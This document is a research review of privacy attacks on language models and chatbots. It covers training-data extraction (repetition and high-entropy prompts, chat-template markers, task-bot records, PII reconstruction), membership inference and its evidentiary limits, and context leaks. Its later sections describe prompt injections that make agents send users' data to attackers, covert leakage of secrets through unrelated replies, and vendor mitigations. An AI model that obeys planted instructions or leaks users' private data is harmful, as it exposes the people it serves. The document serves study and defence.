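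Nobody has fully explained why repetition had this effect. It worked only with words that are a single token. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could repeat multi-token words thousands of times, but with single-token words the probability of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, after which a model has learned to ignore what came before. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the internal state at the repeated tokens came to resemble the state at the start of a text. However, LLaMA 7B did not then produce training data, so this can be only part of the explanation.

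OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not check the passages against it. They merged four public collections of text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, as they had done with open models. A match proves only that the text was publicly available, but it is unlikely to occur by chance. The method misses training text that is not in the four collections. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, but the dataset contained only 70 of those 150.

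To measure leaks of personal data, the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, then looked these up in the dataset. Memorised personal data appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. Among outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data. These percentages count outputs, not people. The 16.9% comes to about 2,500 outputs, while they report recovering the data of "dozens of individuals". The lookup also cannot distinguish a private phone number from one that its owner published on purpose.

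The best evidence that alignment training hides memorised text without removing it comes from a follow-up test. The researchers gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT had already written all of these passages under attack, so natural prompts failed to reveal over 90% of the text it was known to have memorised. An auditor who can query only the finished chatbot may therefore miss most of the memorised text.

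The researchers found the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to answer such requests with a warning that they might break its rules. Refusing the requests blocks one way of extracting the memorised text, but the text remains in the model's weights. The attack did not work on the other commercial models the researchers tried.

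### Later attacks on aligned models

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a more reliable way to push a model off course. They gave 500 repetition prompts to the base model Llama 2 70B. It stopped repeating in 78% of cases, but usually wrote something meaningless. When it did produce memorised text, a run of very uncertain predictions came first. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when the model gives many tokens similar probabilities:

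H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Ko and colleagues used a version of GCG to find short token strings that keep the average entropy high, then let the model continue. On Llama 2 70B, 22.2% of 500 outputs contained at least 50 tokens of verbatim training text, compared with 10.8% for random token strings and 0.2% for repetition. Because 0.2% is a single output, the main comparison offers little evidence about what precedes a leak after repetition. The new attack's higher success rate is better evidence that high entropy is linked to leaks.

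Before attacking aligned models, the researchers had to weaken their alignment training by fine-tuning them on questions paired with answers to other questions. They then ran the attack without the chat template. The table gives the share of 500 outputs that contained a match.

| Attack | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 3-Instruct 70B | Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a word | 0% | 0% | 0% |
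| Random tokens | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text, then snippets from Wikipedia | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning on mismatched answers, then high-entropy tokens | 3.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| The same, allowing up to ten wrong tokens | 8.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's success seems to come from the fine-tuning. On Llama 2-Chat, high-entropy tokens alone succeeded in 1.2% of outputs, no better than random tokens. After the mismatched fine-tuning, random tokens succeeded in 2.4% and high-entropy tokens in 3.0%, a difference of three outputs in 500. The attack as tested requires the model's weights, and all three models date from 2023 or 2024. The results show that alignment training left memorised text in place, but they do not show that a user could extract it from a current hosted chatbot. These percentages are not comparable with the ChatGPT figures, which count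 tokens instead of outputs.

### Recovering the examples used in chat training

Attackers can also target the examples used to train a model to converse. Developers usually introduce the chat template only after pretraining, so a model associates the template's markers with post-training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the markers that begin a user's turn. The models wrote a user's question and then answered it.

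Barbero and colleagues generated a million outputs from OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published its training data, and compared each one with the 939,000 examples from one stage of chat training. Almost nothing matched under the usual test, which counts single-character edits and requires 90% similarity. They then used a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared those lists. In one case, the model had reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The character-based score was 0.70 and the meaning-based score was 0.99. The researchers estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

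This estimate matters most to a developer who worries that a competitor will copy its training examples. A smaller OLMo model trained on the extracted examples performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the originals. For personal data, the right test depends on the kind of information. Counting a phone number with two wrong digits as a match would exaggerate the leak, because it doesn't reveal the real number. But an exact-match test would miss a reworded account of someone's illness, even though it may reveal all the private details.

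The attack works directly only on open models, because a hosted chatbot adds the markers itself and does not let the user write outside their own turn.

### Lee Luda and the reuse of private chats

The examples in OLMo's training data were already public, but some developers train on private conversations. The best-known case is Lee Luda, a chatbot launched by the South Korean company Scatter Lab in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. Scatter Lab also ran apps that analysed people's relationships from their messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and it reused those messages to build the chatbot.

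South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ruled on the case in April 2021. It found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that this did not amount to consent. It fined the company 103.3 million won, or roughly $90,000.

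The chatbot Lee Luda could leak private messages without having memorised them. It chose its replies from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written to other people, so an ordinary reply could be a real person's message, word for word. A chatbot that generates its replies avoids this direct copying but can still memorise the conversations it was trained on.

### Booking records in task bots

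A task bot keeps a structured record of what the user wants. After a few messages about dinner, the record might contain Spanish food, a table for three, 19:00 and a phone number. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, studied bots that use one language model to write this record, choose an action and word the reply. The training loss for each turn is

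−log p(record | conversation) − log p(action | conversation, record, search results) − log p(reply | conversation, record, search results, action)

The conversation appears only to the right of the conditioning bars, as input to the model. Training rewards the model for writing the record, which summarises the user's messages, but never for writing the messages themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the record can be extracted, while the messages are not memorised and cannot be extracted.

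They did not test the first half of this conclusion, and some evidence contradicts a strict version of it. Barbero and colleagues studied a model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to answer mathematics questions. That training rewards answers, not the wording of questions, yet the model reproduced some training questions verbatim. It also gave many of them a higher probability than before the training, in some cases raising it from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues cannot explain this. The record is still the more obvious target in a task bot, because the loss directly rewards the model for reproducing it.

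Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 conversations about restaurants, trains, hotels and similar services. They gave the fine-tuned model only the phrase that introduces a record, with no preceding conversation, and let it complete the record. In a second version of the attack, they supplied the first entries of a real record, as if the attacker already knew part of someone's travel plans. To find out which fields the records use, they had ChatGPT pose as a customer and ask the model varied questions. They ranked the outputs by how likely each was to come from the training data and kept the top 100. The table gives the highest share of these 100 outputs that was correct.

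| What the attacker supplies | Ranking method | Single values | Whole records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Existing | About 67% | 26% |
| Nothing | New | 76% | 42% |
| Part of a real record | New | 100% | Over 70% |

These figures overstate the danger to an individual. A value counts as correct if it occurs anywhere in the training data, and an extracted record counts as correct if it is part of any real record. A record of a train booking on Friday for two people can therefore count as correct without identifying anyone. Without a partial record to start from, the correct records averaged fewer than two entries before ranking, and these were often common details from the start of a conversation. The partial records in the second attack came from the training data, so a real attacker with less accurate information would do worse. The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities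 and a way to make the model start writing at the record. Ordinary customers rarely have either, though an insider or a contractor with access to an internal interface might.

The way developers prepare the data adds to the risk. They usually make each turn of a conversation a separate training example that contains the whole record so far. In a ten-turn conversation, a phone number given in the first turn appears in all ten examples unless the user changes it, while details from later turns appear in fewer. This helps explain why the rest of the record at first became harder to recover as the attacker supplied more of it. The entries left to recover were later ones, which are rarer in the training data. Precision improved again only once the attacker supplied more than about six entries.

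### Personal data in chatbots fine-tuned on conversations

A hospital or law firm might fine-tune a general chatbot on its clients' conversations. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested whether someone who knows a client's name could recover that client's other details from the fine-tuned model. They started with real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model add turns in which the user needs help with a personal task, such as editing an email to a doctor. The names, addresses and birth dates belonged to invented people, so the base model could not have seen them in pretraining. Any improvement in recovering them after fine-tuning must therefore come from the conversations.

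The attack lists possible answers and ranks them by their probability. A common city would rank high for almost anyone, so the researchers corrected for this:

score(c) = log p(c | prompt about the person) − log p(c | prompt about nobody in particular)

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 5% after a patient's name and 4% after a neutral prompt, and gives Boise 1% and 0.01%. Chicago is more probable after the name, but it scores only 0.2, while Boise scores 4.6. The name makes Boise a hundred times more likely, which suggests the model learned the connection in training. The researchers applied the correction to cities and birth dates but not to email addresses, which depend too much on the person's name.

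The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 guesses for Qwen2.5 7B, before and after fine-tuning on the medical conversations. The attacker knew either the name alone or the name and the full conversation with the personal data blacked out.

| Detail | Name only, before | Name only, after | Redacted conversation, before | Redacted conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
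| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

About half of the email addresses recovered in the name-only test need no memorisation, because the model could already guess 7.9% of all the addresses from the names before fine-tuning. The test also allowed a generous fifty guesses. With five, the attacker found 4.6% of the addresses after fine-tuning and 2.5% before. The risk to any one patient from this attack is therefore modest, but an attacker with a list of thousands of names would recover many addresses.

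Knowing the type of data helped the attacker about as much as knowing about the patient. With the patient's name and generic medical text in the right format, the attack found 22.3% of cities and 21.1% of email addresses, about the same as with the patient's own redacted conversation. Makhlouf and colleagues saw a similar effect with blank email headers.

Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a short summary of the patient's symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for email addresses in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one twice that size. The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights are not public. When the attacker had only the patient's name and 50 guesses, the success rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1%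 for cities. Google's interface returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which was enough for a simplified version of the attack.

The design of the dataset probably made leaks more likely. Furukawa and Oprea put the personal data in the chatbot's replies because fine-tuning usually applies the loss only to replies. The same invented person could also appear in several conversations. Details that a user mentions once and the chatbot never repeats should be harder to recover, as with the words of a task bot's user, because the model usually isn't trained to predict them.

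### Leakage over several turns

All these attacks treat each prompt separately, but a chatbot's earlier messages can affect what it reveals later. A previous study found that adding retrieved documents to the context greatly reduces the leakage of training data in a single exchange. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested whether this protection lasts through a ten-turn conversation.

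The researchers used three base models trained on the Enron emails and presented each conversation as plain text with labels for the user and the assistant. The attacker opened with the first twelve words of a real Enron message, usually part of its header, and then used fixed phrases that invite contact details. In half of the tests, the system added two Wikipedia passages at every turn. The researchers had checked that the Wikipedia text contained none of the Enron contact details. They counted an address or phone number only if it was real and absent from everything the model had been given at that turn. This rule excluded the 29% to 53% of raw matches in the main experiment that were already in the input.

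The table gives the average number of real contact details revealed per conversation. "Cleared" means the model received only the current message, and "kept" means it received the whole conversation.

| Model | No retrieval, cleared | No retrieval, kept | Retrieval, cleared | Retrieval, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
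| Pythia, 12 billion | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the history, but only by 26% to 38% when it did not. With the history cleared, random Wikipedia passages of the same length achieved at least 91% of the reduction, so the content of the retrieved passages mattered little. The added text probably works by making the context look less like an email. With the history kept, random passages achieved 47% to 78% of the reduction, but those results were too noisy to show whether relevant passages offer any extra protection.

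With retrieval on, keeping the conversation history multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping only the previous turn had the same effect as keeping all of them, possibly because a single email-like reply is enough to prompt another, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. An operator therefore cannot solve the problem by shortening the chatbot's memory to a few turns. Clearing the memory completely does help, but then the chatbot cannot understand follow-up questions.

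Some of the matches may be guesses, since a longer history gives the model more names to build addresses from. When the researchers removed every address that could be built from words in the input or the reply, keeping the history still multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.4. None of the three models had chat training, which is a more serious limitation. The experiment shows how the context affects the release of memorised text, but a chatbot with alignment training might reveal much less.

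Even when these models revealed real details, they also produced many invented ones. Only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses they generated, and 21% to 40% of the phone numbers, were on the researchers' list.

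## Testing whether a conversation was in the training data

An attacker who extracts a plausible record from a chatbot still has to work out whether it is real or invented. In membership inference, the attacker uses access to the model to try to decide whether the record was in its training data. The test is also useful to someone who already has the record, such as a user who suspects a company trained on their chats.

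The fact that a conversation was in the training data can itself be private. If a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot only on its patients' conversations, showing that a conversation was in the training data also shows that its author is a patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and included hospital discharge records among their datasets for this reason.

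### The game and the main attacks

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set from a population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on tails, a new record from the same population.
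3. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time. Differential privacy limits how much better than that any attacker can do.

The simplest attack uses a loss threshold. Training lowers a model's loss on the training text, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss on a record is below a fixed value. This guess can be wrong because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A stock greeting has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a patient's rambling account of a symptom may have a high loss even after training.

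One correction compares the model with an ordinary compression program, zlib:

score = log(perplexity) / compressed size

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a low score suggests that a message was in the training data. A message that repeats one phrase fifty times also has low perplexity, even if it was not in the training data. Dividing by the message's zlib-compressed size corrects for this, because repetitive text compresses to almost nothing and its score stays high. The correction works less well for a common phrase that occurs only once in the message, because zlib exploits repetition within the message and not how common a phrase is elsewhere.

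A better correction uses a reference model, which is similar to the target but did not train on the record. Suppose the target's average loss is 0.5 on a greeting and 2.0 on a patient's message, and the reference model's is 0.5 and 2.4. A loss threshold would pick out the greeting, while the comparison picks out the patient's message. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and their co-authors introduced, extends this idea to many reference models, half trained with the record x and half without it. The attacker fits a bell curve to the scores of each half and computes

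Λ = p(target's score | trained with x) / p(target's score | trained without x)

Tests on task bots need a similar correction. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual scores rank generic fragments of dialogue, such as greetings, too highly. Their new ranking method corrects for the model's familiarity with these fragments.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue against judging attacks by their average accuracy. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. They also tested the loss threshold attack on a classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where it was right 60% of the time. The attack was good at recognising images that the model had not trained on, but among the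 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time.

They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a low false positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags by mistake). Even these two numbers do not tell an attacker how far to trust a flag. That also depends on the base rate, the share of members among the records tested:

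precision = base rate × true positive rate / (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were in the training data (members), an attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 100 members and 990 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be members. If half of the conversations were members, that share would be about 91%. Laboratory tests usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes a flag look far more reliable than it would be in a search through a large population with few members.

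### Results on images

The table gives LiRA's results with 256 reference models. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia text, and Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on it for 20 passes.

| Training data | Average accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
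| CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| WikiText-103 | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

The attack had slightly higher average accuracy on the text model than on the CIFAR-10 classifier, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found six times as many training-set members among the CIFAR-10 images.

The image figures may overstate the danger to a well-trained classifier. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on a similar classifier and identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard techniques against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and starting from a model already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. These changes also raised accuracy on new images from 93.6% to 97.0%.

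Jebreel and Sánchez also removed an advantage that earlier tests had given the attacker, who could set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members. A real attacker has to set it on reference models. When they did this for the classifier with protection against overfitting, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% but got an average of 0.033%. Precision was 91% at a base rate of 10% and 67% at a base rate of 1%, and it varied widely between models. The images flagged at such low rates also changed considerably from one run to the next.

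Image generators can reveal their training pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attack that generates many images, then uses membership tests to pick out likely copies. It recovered over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. That is a small number, but each copy exposes the picture itself, whereas a successful membership attack on a classifier only confirms that a picture the attacker already has was in the training set.

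### Dates and other false signals in text

Several early studies of large language models reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Many of these studies used old web pages as members and pages from after the model's training as non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison is flawed. In one such dataset, a "member" describes a 2014 hurricane and a "non-member" describes the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. A program can separate the two groups by date and topic without consulting the model, and simple programs of this kind beat the best published attacks.

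When researchers drew the training and non-training examples from the same source, most attacks came close to chance. This could have meant either that the attacks were weak or that training left little trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested the first explanation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA, a stronger attack. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When models were trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is above chance (0.5) but not high.

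A large language model typically processes most of its pretraining text once, while an image classifier processes the same pictures many times. This probably explains much of the difference between them. When Hayes and colleagues trained one model for ten passes, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Fine-tuning also tends to repeat a small dataset, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that studies consistently find fine-tuned models much more vulnerable than pretrained ones. A clinic's fine-tuned chatbot may therefore expose its patients more than a general chatbot exposes the people who wrote its web text.

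Membership inference and extraction are different risks, because a text can be identified as training data and still be hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Even for the most extractable of these, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the next 50.

### The controlled tests of 2026

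*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 chat models, whose training data is public. It matched texts from the training data with texts outside it by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68, which the old zlib ratio reached. On real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection that were used for fine-tuning, the eight better attacks averaged only 0.62, and on a related set used for preference training they performed at chance. Collections of maths problems with a fixed format were much easier to detect, with averages of up to 0.90.

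Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the cleanest experiment so far. They paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, then inserted one chosen at random from each pair into a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training. The developer's released model was an almost perfect reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions.

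After a single exposure, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of 4,832 pairs. But with one threshold for all documents, comparing against the reference model identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of documents were members, over 99% of those flagged would be non-members. Without a reference model, the zlib ratio had an AUC of 0.517. Shi and colleagues did not match documents by difficulty, so part of their AUC of 0.68 may reflect differences in difficulty instead of membership.

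Repetition made individual documents much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the true positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which resemble chat messages more than papers do, were also easier to detect. With a threshold set for these posts alone, the attack found 52% of them after one exposure. Chat training then made the posts harder to detect, lowering their AUC from 0.962 to 0.745, but it preserved 89% of the average effect across all documents.

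### What counts as a record

The game assumes that a record is either in the training set or not, but this is rarely clear-cut for conversations. Thousands of customers may send a support bot nearly the same complaint, and a user may paste in an article that is also on many websites. If the model trained on one copy, it is unclear whether another copy counts as a member.

Researchers use arbitrary cut-offs to decide how much a text can overlap with the training data and still count as a non-member. Shi and colleagues accept a text as a non-member if under 20% of its 13-token sequences occur in the training data, whereas an earlier benchmark allowed up to 80%. Attacks also struggle with overlap. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that they often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. Such an attack can show that a model has memorised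 a group of similar records, but not which of them it trained on.

The opposite error is also possible, because the attacker's copy may differ from the one used in training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX source, the code used to typeset them, then tested the model on text taken from the PDFs. The effect was only about a third as large. A user's exported chat may similarly differ from the version the developer trained on, which may have different speaker labels or names removed.

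### Testing for a person

A person may have hundreds of chats with a dialogue system, and they usually care whether the developer trained on any of them. User-level inference tests for this. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as deciding whether someone contributed to a model's fine-tuning data, given a few samples of their writing that need not have been in that data. An attacker could use a person's public posts to test whether a company had trained on their private chats.

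With m samples x₁ to x_m, a natural score is the average advantage of the fine-tuned model over a reference model:

score = (1/m) Σ [log p_tuned(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ)]

Averaging over several samples helps because their noise partly cancels. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty. The model had trained on those documents, so new samples from the same writer should give a weaker signal.

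The 2023 study calls user inference a realistic attack and finds that the risk depends on how distinctive a person's writing is, how much of it the developer used, and how much the attacker knows about the person. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an earlier attack by Song and Shmatikov that required very few queries and no access to the model's probabilities.

A high score could also mean that the model trained on text by someone else who writes about the same things in the same way. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data gained more log probability per token from the other inserted papers (0.042) than a paper gained from its own insertion (0.023). More samples do not remove this error, because it shifts every sample in the same direction.

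### Membership as evidence

A user who accuses a company of training on their chats has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the company had not done so. Zhang, Das and their co-authors argue that this is impossible for ordinary data and a commercial model. The user would need to know how the same model would have behaved without the chats, and nobody outside the company can retrain it. Comparing the chats with newer ones fails because a difference in the results could come from the dates instead of the training. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts also fails, because other people quote and discuss the published version. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version with a renamed hero, because many web pages mention Harry Potter. Private chats mostly avoid this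 last problem, unless the user pasted in public text.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) takes the opposite view of fine-tuned models. On a model fine-tuned to answer questions, an attack reached an AUC of 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of 20, which the paper describes as potentially strong evidence in court. Banaei and colleagues agree that a claim about a whole collection can be well supported. With their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate. With a weaker reference, the public version of the model from before the insertions, they would have needed 87 pairs. The choice of comparison texts matters even more. When they compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

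Three methods give sounder proof that a conversation was in the training data. The first is extracting a long, distinctive passage verbatim, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce one by chance. The second is a statistical watermark that the owner adds to the text before release. The third is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in advance and later ranks against all the alternatives using the model's probabilities, as in the exposure measure for planted secrets. If the model never trained on the string, the string has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%. The canary test requires access to those probabilities, and it doesn't work for chats that the user has already sent.

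A positive result that is too weak to use in court can still harm the person it concerns. An employer who learns that an applicant's messages were probably in an addiction clinic's training data may act on that without waiting for proof. Jebreel and Sánchez point out that low precision gives people plausible deniability, but they do not claim that it removes the risk. A negative result offers little reassurance, since the near-perfect reference in the OLMo 2 experiment still missed 96% of the documents that the model had seen once.

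## Personal data leaked from the conversation itself

A chatbot can reveal personal data from its context, even if that data was never in its training text. A phone number in the context is easier to extract than one memorised in the model's weights, because the model only has to copy it. The operator can also delete it more easily, and a leak usually affects one user at a time. But the operator often cannot leave the data out, because the assistant needs it for the user's task.

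An assistant has to disclose some personal data to be useful, so a definition of leakage has to separate proper disclosures from improper ones. Many researchers use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting the information came from. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a heart condition. An assistant that passes the diagnosis on to a specialist follows the norms of medicine. If the same assistant later fills in the patient's loan application and mentions the diagnosis to the lender, it violates them. Because both messages contain the same diagnosis, a filter that searches for diagnoses would block both or let both through.

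### Earlier messages in a shared session

The simplest attack needs a second person in the same session. That person might hijack another user's chat, or use a public custom chatbot whose creator built it from private conversations. In *Reconstruct Your Previous Conversations!*, Chu, Sha and colleagues (2024) tested this attack on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They held a conversation as the first user, then, as the attacker, asked the model to repeat what the first user had written. They scored how closely the output matched the original, on a scale where refusals usually fell below 0.2 and near-complete copies above 0.8.

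Plain requests scored an average of 0.79 on GPT-3.5 and 0.25 on GPT-4. When the attacker instead asked the model to do an ordinary new task that required the earlier messages, GPT-4's average rose to about 0.70. Such a request is hard to refuse because the real user might well make it, and nothing in the context shows that someone else is typing.

Chu and colleagues also tried adding a note that the conversation was private, or examples of refusals. In conversations about recommendations, the note lowered GPT-3.5's score for plain requests by 0.27 and the examples lowered it by 0.50, but neither fully stopped the disguised requests. Newer models refuse direct requests more reliably. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) made 160 direct requests for a secret to eight commercial models, and no model revealed it. An operator can avoid the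 problem altogether by starting every user with an empty context and keeping private chats out of custom chatbots. Returning users then have to repeat themselves, and creators have to rewrite what they worked out in private as general instructions.

### Planted instructions that send data away

A prompt injection becomes a privacy leak when the assistant also has private data and a way to send it out. Opening a web page can be enough, even without an email tool. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request.

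In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in data that a fictitious bank's assistant had to read. They were trying to extract details the assistant had seen while working for the user, such as an account balance or address. On average, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time across 16 tasks and 15% across a larger set of 48. The attacks worked best when the user's own task already involved looking up data or authorising something.

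The models leaked passwords much less often than other data. Requests for the password alone failed on every model except Llama 4, while requests for only other data had success rates as high as 93%, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some models revealed the password when the attacker asked for it along with two other details. Safety training apparently taught these models more about which data is sensitive than about who may receive it. Under contextual integrity, sending someone's bank balance to a stranger is also a privacy breach.

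Wording can matter as much as the type of data. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that six models refused openly worded attempts to steal a secret. When the attacks instead presented sending the secret as a routine technical requirement, the most effective wordings raised the success rate on GPT-4o, by then an old model, from 0% to 100%. Removing the instruction to keep the secret confidential raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference that could be chance. The models seem to have mistaken the attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, so a stricter confidentiality rule would probably not have helped much.

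Newer models are vulnerable too. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) took over the task of ChatGPT running GPT-5.3 in 121 of 168 attempts with a new technique, compared with 4 of 136 for an older one. The attacker had to predict what the user would ask. Taking over the task does not by itself leak anything, but they also made ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, send an invented user's birthday to their server. They demonstrated this leak only once, so it has no success rate.

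Researchers found such a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, which people were already using. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes the ShadowLeak attack, in which a restructuring email like the one in OpenAI's example contained hidden instructions for the agent to send an employee's name and address to an outside site. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the researchers said a business customer would find the theft almost impossible to detect.

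Since injections are hard to recognise, OpenAI also tries to block the final transfer of data. According to OpenAI, its Safe Url check looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, then asks the user for permission or blocks the transfer. This occasionally interrupts the user. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's post, points out that an assistant can still leak a little information through its choice of permitted pages.

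A stricter option, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, limits the network requests that could carry data out, but injections can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the setting turns off live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features. This makes the assistant much less useful, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says most users do not need it.

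### Secrets that affect harmless replies

An operator can search every reply for a secret with ordinary code, but this finds only replies that contain it. Fairoze and colleagues showed that a model can refuse to state a secret and still reveal it through replies about something else.

The researchers told the eight commercial models to keep a number secret, then made unrelated requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length. To interpret the replies, they trained a small language model, the decoder, on replies that each commercial model had produced with known secrets. A real attacker could do the same by putting their own secrets into a public model's context. With the best combination of request and decoder, the researchers recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude and 44% from Gemini,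 compared with 0.01% by guessing. With Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, they did no better than chance on four-digit secrets.

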